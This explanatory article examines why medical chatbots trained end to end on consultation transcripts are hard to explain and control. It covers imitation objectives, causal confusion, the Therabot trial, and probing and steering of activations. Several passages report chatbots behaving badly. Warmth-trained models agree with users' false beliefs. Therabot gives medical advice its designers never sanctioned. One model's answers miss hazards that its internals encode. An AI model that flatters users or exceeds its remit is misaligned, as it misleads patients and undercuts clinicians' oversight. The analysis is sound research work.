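# Medical chatbots trained end to end: the limits of explaining and controlling them, and structured dialogue policies as a remedy

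## How chatbots are trained on doctor-patient conversations

A medical chatbot is a program that converses with patients about their health in ordinary language. Some give only general information, while others ask about symptoms, suggest a diagnosis or recommend a drug, much as a doctor would in an online consultation. Many people also use general-purpose chatbots for this. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness.

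By 2020 researchers were building medical chatbots by collecting written consultations from websites where doctors answer patients, and training a single model to produce the reply the doctor had typed. Other researchers objected that nobody can find out why such a system gave an answer, and that a clinic has no reliable way to control it. They favour using one component, the dialogue policy, to choose what to ask or say, and another to put that choice into words.

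If a parent writes to an online clinic that a two-year-old has had a fever and a cough for three days, a doctor might ask how high the temperature went, ask whether the child is breathing fast, or immediately recommend a medicine. A chatbot also has to produce one of these replies. The dispute is about what determines which reply it produces, and whether the people running the clinic can know or change that.

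### Predicting the doctor's next word

A language model is a program that takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in some Chinese models, a single character. To write a reply, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *MedDialog*, give the formula for medical replies. Let $s$ be the conversation so far and $t$ the doctor's reply, consisting of the tokens $t_1$ to $t_n$. Then

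$$p(t \mid s) = p(t_1 \mid s)\prod_{i=2}^{n} p(t_i \mid s, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the conversation and the tokens before it. Suppose the doctor in the fever case typed "Any fast breathing", and each word counts as one token. If the model gives "Any" a probability of 0.1, "fast" 0.02 after "Any", and "breathing" 0.5 after "Any fast", the probability of the whole reply is 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.001.

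Training changes the model's parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it, so that the recorded replies become more probable. A product of many small numbers is awkward to compute with, so programmers maximise its logarithm, summed over all the recorded replies:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(s,t)} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(t_i \mid s, t_1, \ldots, t_{i-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters. The score rises only when the model assigns a higher probability to what a doctor typed. The formula has no term for whether the child has pneumonia or whether breathing was the right thing to ask about.

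Generating a reply with the finished model also involves chance. Zeng and colleagues had their models draw at random from the 50 most likely tokens at each step, so the same message could get two different replies.

### One model or several components

Dialogue systems used to have more parts. *PlugMed* (2023), a paper on medical dialogue, lists four steps in the older modular design, which engineers also call a pipeline. For the feverish two-year-old they would run roughly like this:

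| Step | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Understanding | Turn the message into labelled facts | Age: two. Fever, cough. Duration: three days |
| State tracking | Update the dialogue state, the record of what is known so far | Fever: present. Cough: present. Fast breathing: not yet asked about |
| Dialogue policy | Pick the next dialogue act, the function the reply will serve | Ask about a symptom: fast breathing |
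| Wording module | Turn the dialogue act into a sentence | "Is your child breathing faster than usual?" |

The policy can be a set of rules that doctors wrote, or a learned model. According to *A Review of Dialogue Systems* (2021), developers usually train a learned policy on recorded examples first, then refine it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. With either kind of policy, the state and the chosen act exist as data that an engineer can print after every turn.

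Researchers had practical reasons for leaving this design. *A Survey on Dialogue Systems* (2017) notes that it requires a lot of handcrafting, which makes a system hard to move to a new subject. It also describes the problem of credit assignment, which is that when a conversation goes badly, it is hard to work out which component to correct. Zhi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinventing Clinical Dialogue*, point out that a failure in one module spreads to the modules after it. If the understanding step misses the "no" in "no wheezing", even a good policy works from a false record.

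An end-to-end chatbot uses one trained model to turn the conversation directly into the next reply. According to the survey *Medical Dialogue* (2024), such a model is trained without "intermediate supervision", meaning that nobody labels the steps between the patient's message and the answer. Some researchers use the term more loosely, for systems that have separate neural networks for understanding the message, deciding how to respond and wording the reply, all trained together. VRBot, the system in *Semi-Supervised Variational Reasoning for Medical Dialogue Generation* (2021), is called end-to-end although it explicitly models the patient's state and the physician's action. The complaint that end-to-end chatbots are hard to interpret and control refers to the single-model kind.

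### MedDialog and the first large imitators

Training a chatbot by imitation requires many consultations, and privacy makes them hard to get. Zeng and colleagues collected theirs from public websites. The Chinese part of their MedDialog corpus contains 3.4 million conversations held on haodf.com between 2010 and 2020, covering 172 specialties. The English part contains 260,000 conversations from iCliniq and HealthCareMagic.

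The Chinese dialogues in MedDialog average 3.3 utterances. Every English one has exactly two, the patient's message and the doctor's answer, so a chatbot trained only on the English part gets no examples of a doctor asking something and then using the reply. *MidMed* (2023) reused the Chinese part, observed that short dialogues were usually of poor quality, and kept only those with more than four utterances, a threshold the average MedDialog conversation doesn't meet.

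*MedDialog* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2020), an earlier preprint about the same corpus, includes a consultation with a 39-year-old woman whose mild chest pain had come and gone for four days. The doctor sends only one message, which asks whether she has heartburn and then, without waiting for an answer, recommends a muscle relaxant, vitamin B12 tablets, a change of diet and weight loss. In training, the model has to imitate that whole message as one target.

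Zeng and colleagues turned each transcript into input-target pairs, one for every message from the doctor. The message was the target, and everything either party had written before it was the input. If the doctor in the fever case first asks about breathing and later recommends paracetamol, the transcript yields two pairs, and the second pair's input includes the parent's answer about breathing. The 2.7 million conversations they set aside for training produced 4.5 million pairs.

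Zeng and colleagues trained three chatbots on these conversations. One, a Transformer (the neural network design behind nearly all current language models), had no prior training. The other two, GPT and BERT-GPT, had already learned from general Chinese text. BERT-GPT predicted the doctors' replies best, with a perplexity of 8.2 against 9.5 and 9.7. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so 8.2 means that the model was about as unsure of each next character as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. Yet the replies BERT-GPT wrote overlapped least with the doctors' own, scoring 0.5% on BLEU-4, a measure that compares runs of up to four tokens. The best of the three scored only 1.8%. Zeng and colleagues rightly caution against reading much into these scores, since many different replies to a patient can be valid, but that leaves open how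 to tell a good reply from a bad one.

The printed sample replies vary in quality. GPT advised a patient who had been hoarse on and off for years to have a laryngoscope examination if the throat was normal, and also if it was abnormal. For a child with recurring eczema, BERT-GPT recommended one tablet of the antihistamine ebastine at bedtime. Zeng and colleagues call this reply clinically informative and accurate, though it includes no question about the child's age or weight. The doctor in the transcript had only referred the family to a dermatology institute.

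Five students rated replies to 100 conversations about COVID-19, after the models had trained further on that subject. On a scale of 1 to 5, the best chatbot got 2.93 for relevance and 3.44 for human-likeness, against 3.42 and 3.78 for the real doctors. The students also rated how informative the replies were, but not whether they were medically correct.

### ChatDoctor

Three years later, developers could start from much stronger general models. In *ChatDoctor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta with seven billion parameters, by training it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples. They first used 52,000 instructions with answers from Stanford University's Alpaca project to teach it basic conversation. They then used 100,000 consultations from HealthCareMagic, after filtering out very short exchanges and replies with errors. This second round took three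 hours on six graphics processors.

The researchers tested ChatDoctor and ChatGPT on patients' questions from iCliniq and compared their answers with those of the site's doctors using BERTScore, which matches words by similarity of meaning. ChatDoctor scored 0.8446 and ChatGPT 0.8406. The difference of 0.004 is statistically significant (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹¹) but small.

Similarity to a doctor's reply is also a doubtful measure of safety. One patient had felt a sharp pain near the spine while lifting weights, now had pain on every breath, and asked whether to go to urgent care. ChatGPT said yes. The iCliniq doctor suspected a muscle strain and advised ibuprofen and rest, and ChatDoctor gave much the same answer. Li and colleagues count this similarity in ChatDoctor's favour. But the doctor also told the patient to get immediate help if the pain seriously disturbed breathing, and ChatDoctor's reply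 has no such warning.

Li and colleagues added a retrieval step to the trained model. ChatDoctor extracts keywords from the question, looks them up in Wikipedia or in a disease database the team compiled, and writes its answer from the passages it finds. This let it answer questions about mpox and a drug that US regulators had approved only in March 2023. The team still limited ChatDoctor to academic research and called the partial unpredictability of such models "unacceptable in the medical field".

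### What changed by 2026

Few developers now rely on transcripts alone. They usually start with a general model such as Claude, Gemini or GPT, and the simplest way to adapt one is to write instructions for it. In *Emotional and Literacy Adaptation in Large Language Model–Based Medical Guidance*, Casino, Martínez-Ballesté and Batista (2026) gave four general models a patient's profile and a description of the desired tone and reading level, without any training. The models matched the requested reading level almost every time, but matched the tone less reliably.

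Developers also train on judgments of the model's own answers. OpenAI reported in June 2026 that physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses, and that researchers turn this feedback into rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring further answers. When it launched its products for hospitals in January, OpenAI (2026) had already written that the physicians' feedback "directly informed model training". Transcripts don't contain this kind of feedback, such as a doctor's judgment that the model's answer was overconfident.

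Reinforcement learning relies less on imitation. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash hold whole consultations, up to 60 messages long, with simulated patients drawn from 57,000 generated cases. A program graded each consultation on criteria such as diagnosis, communication and safety, and training favoured the behaviour that scored well. With difficult or deceptive simulated patients, diagnostic accuracy rose from 81% to 88%. Clinicians who compared 97 cases side by side, without knowing which system was which, preferred the trained model in 87.6%. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) reports that a trained agent did better than its untrained base model in 76.7% of 60 matched pairs of interviews in which psychiatrists played the patients. Both experiments compare a model with its own earlier version. They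 are good evidence that practice improves consultations, but they don't show whether anyone can explain or direct what the trained model does.

Liévin and colleagues argue that correcting a model one message at a time cannot teach it when to stop taking a history and start investigating. Developers still use imitation as a first stage of training, however. *PCQC* (2026) describes how fine-tuning on examples gives a model the basic ability to hold a consultation, and reinforcement learning then improves its choice of questions. Google's AMIE, a research system for clinical conversations, first learned from consultations that a model had simulated with itself.

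The word "policy" can mislead here, because researchers in reinforcement learning use it for whatever chooses the actions. In *ResidencyRL* that is the entire language model, so there is no separate policy that a clinician could read. Although training has changed a great deal since MedDialog, many systems of 2026 still use one model to take in the conversation and produce the reply, which is the feature that critics object to.

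### The objection of 2022

*A Benchmark for Automatic Medical Consultation System* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides collections of medical dialogue into those with expert labels and those without. Researchers mostly use the unlabelled collections, such as MedDialog, to train end-to-end chatbots that generate replies. According to the paper, these replies "lack interpretability and controllability", which is a strong limitation in healthcare.

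Chen and colleagues make that claim in one sentence of a survey of related work. They do not define the two terms there, and none of their experiments tests the claim. However, a few lines earlier they suggest that imitating real doctors' conversations may be the best strategy. They want the transcripts labelled, and their paper introduces a labelled corpus, IMCS-21, that can be used to train a dialogue policy.

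Others have held much the same view. The developers of *MEDCOD* (2021) let an expert system decide which question to ask and a neural network phrase it, and they expected controllability from the modular half. Zhi and colleagues, writing in 2025 about far stronger models, still fault them as "reactive and stateless". What none of these writers gives is the whole argument from the design of the chatbot to the need for a policy. Written out, it takes five premises:

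1. An end-to-end chatbot keeps no explicit dialogue state and makes no explicit decision. When it asks the parent about fast breathing, no record exists that breathing was still unknown or that the system chose to ask about it.
2. Because of this, nobody can properly explain its answers.
3. Clinics need explanation and control. If the chatbot recommends a medicine for the child, someone has to be able to check the grounds and, if they are bad, stop it from happening again.
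4. Nobody can steer such a model well enough by other means, such as written instructions, further training or a filter on its replies.
5. An explicit dialogue policy supplies what is missing.

Each of these claims could be wrong even if the others are right. MedDialog's chatbots, by design, do not store a decision. Researchers might still find the basis for an answer by examining the network's internals, or by changing the input and seeing how the answer changes. How much explanation and control a clinic needs depends on the chatbot's task. A service that tells parents what a fever is needs less of both than one that sets a dose.

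The premise that these chatbots are hard to steer is probably the most outdated. In 2022 it typically referred to small models that could only continue a conversation, which gave a clinic few ways to control them. Some newer models can adjust their reading level on request, but that falls far short of ensuring that they never recommend the wrong drug.

An explicit policy can be easy to read and still be unsafe. A policy under which the chatbot never asks about breathing, for example, would be dangerous for the two-year-old. And if the wording module is itself a language model, it can write a sentence that doesn't match the act the policy selected.

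## Why training on transcripts hides the reasons and the decisions

An end-to-end chatbot, by design, has no explicit dialogue state and makes no explicit decisions. Training it on many good consultations may not make up for this, because it is hard to learn doctors' reasons by imitating their replies. The difficulty comes partly from how a model stores what it learns and partly from what transcripts leave out.

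### One set of weights

When a doctor asks the parent about fast breathing, the question combines a medical fact (fast breathing can be a sign of pneumonia), a strategy (rule out the dangerous condition before giving advice) and a choice of words. In a modular system, an engineer can change the words without changing the medical content. An end-to-end chatbot computes all three with the same parameters (weights), and each training example adjusts them together.

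This matters when someone wants to change only the chatbot's manner. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five language models to write more warmly. The models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the errors included problematic medical advice. The warmer models also agreed more often with users' false beliefs, particularly when the user expressed sadness.

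In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that warmth was to blame. They fine-tuned three models on 15,870 conversations that people had held with ChatGPT, once with the replies rewritten to sound warm and once with the replies unchanged. The unchanged replies did about as much damage as the warm ones. A DeepSeek-R1 model's accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 68% to 58% with the unchanged replies and to 59% with the warm ones, though a Llama model lost only two or three points on the same exam. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the damage to a mismatch between casual conversations and the tasks in the tests. When they trained on 4,803 examples that matched the tasks, warm replies did not lower the DeepSeek model's accuracy on maths problems, whereas the warm ChatGPT conversations had lowered it by 23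 points.

Shi and colleagues probably have the better explanation, since they ran the comparison that the earlier experiment lacked. But on either explanation, attempts to change how a model converses also changed how much medicine it got right, and researchers discovered this only by testing it separately. A clinic that fine-tunes a chatbot to sound friendlier would have to recheck its medical answers.

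### The typical reply

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 doctors receive the message about the feverish two-year-old. Seventy advise rest, 20 ask about breathing and 10 refer the child to a clinic. Suppose also that asking is the right move, because the message doesn't mention breathing. If the model gives these replies the probabilities $p_{rest}$, $p_{ask}$ and $p_{refer}$, its average training score is

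$$0.7 \log p_{rest} + 0.2 \log p_{ask} + 0.1 \log p_{refer}$$

This score is highest when the probabilities equal the doctors' frequencies, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives −0.80 with natural logarithms. A model that asked about breathing in 90% of cases, advised rest in 7% and referred the patient in 3% would score −2.23. Training would therefore push this better model back towards the doctors' frequencies. More transcripts don't help, because they only make the estimate of those frequencies more accurate.

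The reply a parent gets then depends on how the program chooses. If it always chooses the most likely reply, every parent gets the advice to rest, and none gets the question that a fifth of the doctors asked. If it samples, seven parents in ten get the advice and one in five gets the question. The program then picks at random, so there is no medical reason why one parent gets the advice and another gets the question.

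The program picks one token at a time, not a whole reply, so phrasing can also affect which reply it gives. Suppose the 70 doctors who advise rest open their messages in ten different ways, with seven doctors using each, while all 20 who ask about breathing begin with "Any". The most likely first word is then "Any", so a program that always picks the most likely token asks about breathing. That is the right question, but the program asks it only because doctors happen to word it alike.

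### What the doctor saw

The ten doctors who referred the child may have relied on information that wasn't in the parent's message, such as a photograph, an earlier record or a visit the week before. If so, the transcript records the referral but not the reason for it. A model trained to imitate these doctors can learn how often they refer children, but not how to tell which children to refer.

Hidden grounds also cause trouble later in the conversation. Suppose that doctors on a website can watch a video of each child, that the transcripts omit the videos, and that one child in ten is seriously ill. The doctors refer 90% of the ill children and advise rest for all the others. Among the children who get the advice to rest, the share who are ill is

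$$P(\text{ill} \mid \text{rest}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 1} \approx 0.011$$

In the transcripts, advice to rest is good evidence that a child is well, because a doctor watched the video before giving it. When the chatbot generates the same advice, no one has watched the video, and the risk is still 10%. But the chatbot continues the conversation as the transcripts would, so giving this advice makes it more likely to offer further reassurance.

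Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this self-delusion. Their remedy is to treat the model's own outputs as interventions, which aren't evidence of the causes that would have led an expert to do the same. In the example, the intervention is written $do(\text{rest})$, and $P(\text{ill} \mid do(\text{rest}))$ stays at 0.1. Their own illustration has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog, and an expert who knows which is which. A model that has learned from the expert without access to this knowledge picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize.

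Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambling game with five levers. The expert knew the best lever and pulled it 60% of the time, while the imitator played 20 rounds without knowing which lever was best. In two of the three games they show, an imitator that treated its own past choices as evidence of the best lever settled on a wrong one and mostly kept pulling it. When the imitator treated those choices as interventions instead, it found the best lever in all three games. They conclude that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions".

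*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) applies the same reasoning to language models, whose earlier words can serve as evidence for things nobody observed. In its example, a stock trader buys on private information, so the trader's purchases predict a rising price in a way that an imitator's don't.

How much this matters in a clinic depends on how much the doctor knew that is missing from the transcript. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the observations reveal most of what the expert knew. If a doctor on a consultation website sees only the patient's typed messages, the transcript contains nearly everything the doctor knew about the case. It leaves out much more if the doctor has also examined the patient.

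### Causal confusion

A model trained by imitation can learn the wrong reason for an action even when the real reason is in its training data. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. If the camera image includes the dashboard, the network can learn to brake when the dashboard's brake light is on. This rule predicts the human's braking very well, because the light comes on whenever the human brakes. But it is useless when the network drives, because the light stays off until the network brakes. If the dashboard is covered during training, the same network learns to brake for pedestrians.

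The authors tested this by adding a marker of the player's previous move to several simple control tasks and video games. In the game Pong, the imitator with the marker predicted the expert's moves better than the one without it, and played worse. They also cite an earlier experiment with simulated driving, in which one network received the car's past positions and the other didn't:

| Measure | With history | Without history |
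| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity on held-out human driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven (higher is better) | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions (lower is better) | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions (lower is better) | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The network that imitated better had nearly twice as many collisions. MedDialog compared its chatbots by their perplexity on doctors' replies, which also measures imitation, so a lower perplexity doesn't guarantee a better consultation.

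A chatbot always receives the history, including its own earlier messages. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with models trained by imitation that learn to repeat the previous action because experts often do so. A hypothetical medical equivalent might be a chatbot that recommends a drug after three questions because doctors usually do, whatever the patient answered. All these experiments concern driving, games and simulated machines, so they show how imitation can fail but not how often medical chatbots fail this way.

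Roboticists haven't solved the problem. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), the only general remedy is to ask the expert what to do while the learner is acting, which takes a lot of effort. Otherwise, each known case has needed its own fix. Some researchers reject the problem's name and attribute the problem to feedback between a learner's actions and what it sees next. In the case the 2026 paper analyses, copying part of the input is the exact solution to the imitation problem, so no amount of data stops the learner from copying.

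Asking the expert works because the expert responds to the situation the learner has created. Ortega and colleagues recommend a similar remedy for self-delusion. Physicians do something similar when they review a chatbot's own replies, and reinforcement learning with simulated patients exposes a model to the results of its own questions. Both problems should therefore be less severe in newer systems than in the chatbots of 2020, but neither method leaves a record of why the model asked its questions.

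### Therabot

The choice of transcripts can strongly affect how a medical chatbot responds, as researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States found when they built Therabot for psychotherapy. Nick Jacobson, a clinical psychologist on the team, described its history in a 2025 interview, *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?*, on the podcast What's Your Problem? The team began in 2019 by training Therabot on hundreds of thousands of conversations from online peer-support forums, because studies had found that such groups help people. But when a researcher typed that he felt depressed and asked what to do, the chatbot gave a reply that was typical of the forums but would be terrible from a therapist. It said that it could hardly get out of bed and wanted its life to be over.

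The team trained the next version on transcripts of thousands of videos made for training psychotherapists. The chatbot now answered the same message with "mm hmm". Within about five turns it usually traced the user's problems to a parent, as The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) also recounts. Clinicians found only about one reply in ten acceptable. Jacobson blames the format, because a therapist who says "mm hmm" is also nodding and watching the client, and the transcript records neither. The model therefore learned the reply without the context in which it made sense.

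The team then gave up on recorded conversations and wrote both sides of imaginary therapy sessions, working chapter by chapter through treatment manuals that had done well in randomized trials. A colleague reviewed every dialogue before it went into training. More than 100 people put in over 100,000 hours. About six months before the launch of ChatGPT, the team judged about 90% of the chatbot's replies to be what it wanted. It spent two more years looking for dangerous replies, such as diet tips for a user with an eating disorder, and wrote new dialogues to correct each one.

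The team rated its own product and changed the underlying models over the years, so this is not a controlled comparison. Jacobson told CrisisTalk that the versions in the later trial used Falcon and Llama 2, two openly available models. Still, a jump from 10% to 90% is large, and the data obviously explain the first two failures.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports a trial of Therabot with 210 adults recruited through online advertisements. All had depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave half of them Therabot immediately and put the other half on a waiting list. Users got a daily prompt for four weeks and could keep using the app for another four.

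Symptoms fell significantly more among Therabot users than among people on the waiting list, at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports average reductions of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorders. Participants sent an average of 260 messages over about six hours, and rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist.

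The trial's weak point is that its control group was a waiting list. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center who was not involved in the trial, told reporters that this design can't show whether ChatGPT, or even a game of Tetris, would have helped as much. Heinz and colleagues themselves call for a trial with an active comparison group.

The smaller numbers are more relevant to control. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as users expressing suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies, including medical advice. Jacobson says the team had not expected this. Several people described symptoms of sexually transmitted infections, and Therabot told them how to treat these instead of sending them to a doctor. Jacobson thought the advice was fairly reasonable, but the team had never wanted Therabot to give medical advice, so they contacted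 the users and recommended seeing a doctor.

Accounts differ on when the staff saw such messages. According to The Star, a person reviewed every message before the user received it. Jacobson says he usually reviewed a message within about an hour after it was sent. If he is right, the reviewers could correct a bad reply only after it had been sent.

Expert-written dialogues clearly improved what Therabot said. They let the team control its responses only by writing more dialogues, then training and testing again, which works only for failures somebody has already found. Seven years after the project began, Valley News reported that Therabot was still available only within approved research studies.

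### A patient state inside the network

One objection is that an end-to-end chatbot may keep track of the patient without a hand-designed table. Predicting a doctor's next question is easier with some idea of what the patient might have, so training could produce an internal record. Even *Semi-Supervised Variational Reasoning for Medical Dialogue Generation*, which presents VRBot, a system with an explicit state, describes earlier systems as relying on "implicit representation", a weaker criticism than saying they had no representation at all.

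In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found some direct evidence for this in their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example they traced, the network identified candidate diagnoses from the reported symptoms and used them to help choose its follow-up question. One example doesn't show that this happens in every consultation, but it does show that such models can do more than string together likely words.

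It helps to be exact about what an explicit state would contain. Zhi and colleagues describe it as a belief state, a probability for every condition the patient might have, which the system updates after each answer:

$$b_t(s') \propto Z(o_t \mid s', a_{t-1}) \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s)$$

Here $b_{t-1}(s)$ is the earlier probability of condition $s$, and $T$ is the chance that the patient has since moved from $s$ to $s'$. $Z$ is the chance of getting the answer $o_t$ from a patient in condition $s'$, after the system's question $a_{t-1}$. Suppose the probability of pneumonia starts at 5%, and fast breathing occurs in 60% of children with pneumonia and 10% of the others. If the parent answers yes and the illness hasn't changed, the probability rises to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.095), or 24%. A clinician could read the 24%, and change the 60% if they doubted it.

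Researchers look for something comparable inside a network by training a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the network's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, did this with 400 short patient cases, of which physicians had labelled 144 as hazardous. They also asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a general model from Alibaba, to assess each case in its own words. Its answers flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. Yet a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen hazardous case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

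Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's knowledge and its actions. The subtraction is dubious because the two percentages measure different things, and both are open to challenge. The 45% came from a keyword search of the answers, and a better search raises it to 73%. The probe's AUROC of 98.2% is probably inflated, because a physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that detected only who had written the text would already reach about 83%. There is very likely still a gap, but it is smaller than 53 points.

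Basu and colleagues also tried to use the models' internal information to make them catch the hazards they had missed, by changing the activations while the models computed their answers. They included Steerling-8B, a model designed to be readable, which has a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down.

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
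| --- | --- | --- |
| Steerling-8B, hazard-related concepts turned off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts turned off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, 20 hazard-related features amplified | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, activations shifted towards those of detected hazards, layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, the same shift, layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The last two rows show the strongest setting for each method. Even the best result left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. In Steerling-8B, changing the relevant concepts did no better than changing random ones.

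A second experiment suggests why such corrections fail. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) examined medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from others in 71.6% of cases, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the activations away from the error, and none improved accuracy. Deleting the direction that marked the error lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while deleting random directions had almost no effect. Liu attributes this to overlap between the error signal and the computation the model needs to answer at all.

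The same tools did steer whether the model refuses a request, so only some behaviours are separable. Both experiments also used models with seven or eight billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and did not change the weights. Basu and colleagues think further training might succeed where these adjustments failed.

Clinicians therefore cannot yet use a state simply because it exists inside the network. A probe detects only what it was trained to detect, and training it requires labelled cases. Without a probe for fast breathing, nobody can see whether the model has encoded the fact that the parent never mentioned it. Even when a probe finds a mistake, correcting the activation may not change the reply. Probes could still provide warnings. Basu and colleagues suggest using one to flag risky cases for human review, and Liu's probe gave a weak but usable signal of when an answer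 was likely to be wrong, with an AUROC of 0.61.

Steerling-8B's concepts have names that a doctor can read, but almost all of them stay close to zero, and the model can pass information around them. A structured dialogue policy could fail in the same way if the component that writes the reply could also read the whole conversation and ignore the explicit dialogue state.

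## What counts as an explanation of a chatbot's medical answer

When a medical chatbot asks whether a feverish two-year-old is breathing fast, at least four different things could count as an explanation of why it asked.

| Kind of explanation | What it might contain in the fever case | How to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision trace | Fast breathing: not yet asked about. Chosen act: ask about fast breathing | Change the recorded act and see whether the reply changes |
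| Written rationale | "Fast breathing can be a sign of pneumonia, so I should ask about it" | Plant a cause and see whether the rationale mentions it, or alter the rationale and see whether the answer changes |
| Input attribution | "Fever" and "cough" mattered, "three days" did not | Delete the words and run the model again |
| Internal account | Activations that represent pneumonia make a question about breathing more likely | Change those activations and see whether the question disappears |

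A modular system works in separate steps, so it produces a decision trace as it runs. A rationale is text that the model writes before its answer, or that it can write afterwards when a user asks for reasons. Researchers call a rationale that comes before the answer a chain of thought or a reasoning trace. Input attribution estimates how much each part of the patient's message affected the answer. An internal account describes the computation inside the network.

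Any of these can be faithful or merely plausible, a distinction that Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg set out in 2020. A faithful explanation states what actually produced the answer, while a plausible one convinces the reader. The program that asks about breathing does so only because doctors happen to begin that question with the same word. "Fast breathing can be a sign of pneumonia" would be a plausible explanation of its question but not a faithful one. "The most likely first word was 'Any'" would be faithful but wouldn't help the parent.

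### Who needs which explanation

A clinician treating the child has to decide whether to act on the chatbot's reply. It is most useful to know which facts the reply relied on and which facts nobody has established yet, and a decision trace lists both. A written rationale can help even if it is unfaithful, because the clinician can check its argument, such as whether fast breathing is a sign of pneumonia, without knowing what happened inside the network. The rationale becomes dangerous when it leaves out the real cause of the reply and the clinician would have rejected that cause, such as an old mistake in the patient's record.

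The parent needs to know why the question matters and what would change the advice, for example that a child who is breathing fast should see a doctor today. These reasons have to be medically true, but most parents can't check them. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) asked five physicians and ten laypeople to rate replies from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians rated ChatGPT's replies the most accurate and the least likely to cause harm. The laypeople rated all three about equally well. The ChatGPT replies that the physicians rated more accurate tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand. Ten laypeople with an average age of about 25 don't represent patients in general, but nothing in their ratings suggests that patients would notice a weaker answer.

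Suppose instead that the chatbot advised rest, and the child turned out to have pneumonia. An investigator has to find what actually caused the advice to judge whether the same thing will happen to the next child. A plausible but unfaithful rationale is worse than none, because the investigator may accept it and stop looking. The investigator needs the decision trace, if there is one, and the exact input and model version to rerun the case. An internal account would also help, if anyone could supply one.

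### Two chatbots, one question

A chatbot with a dialogue policy and an end-to-end chatbot could both reply to the parent's message with "Is your child breathing faster than usual?" The first keeps a dialogue state, in which fast breathing is marked "not yet asked about". Its dialogue policy picks "ask about fast breathing" from a list of possible acts, and a wording module that receives only this act writes the sentence.

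Any reader can tell from the second chatbot's reply that its dialogue act is a question about breathing. But the first chatbot's log also records that the system treated breathing as unknown, and which other acts were available. If the first chatbot's policy consists of rules, an engineer can use them to work out what it would have done if the parent had already mentioned fast breathing. There may be no such facts to find about the second chatbot, because it did not have to compare "ask about breathing" with "refer the child" to produce its reply.

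Experiments can still reveal a lot about the second chatbot. In a hypothetical test, the team runs the parent's message 100 times and gets the question in 90 runs, then adds "he is breathing normally" and gets it in only three. The question evidently depends on whether the parent has mentioned breathing. But this result describes a tendency and doesn't explain why one particular parent got the question. Long consultations are harder to study this way because each earlier message is another thing to vary.

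The first chatbot isn't fully explained either. If its policy is a neural network, the log records which act the policy selected but not why. The dialogue state may also be wrong. The log explains the reply only because the wording module received no other input. An engineer can check that the act determined the reply by changing the act to "ask about the temperature" and seeing whether the reply changes accordingly.

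The second chatbot could also write down its decision before it replies. Many current models do something similar when they produce a reasoning trace, so they might seem to have a log after all.

### Planting a cause

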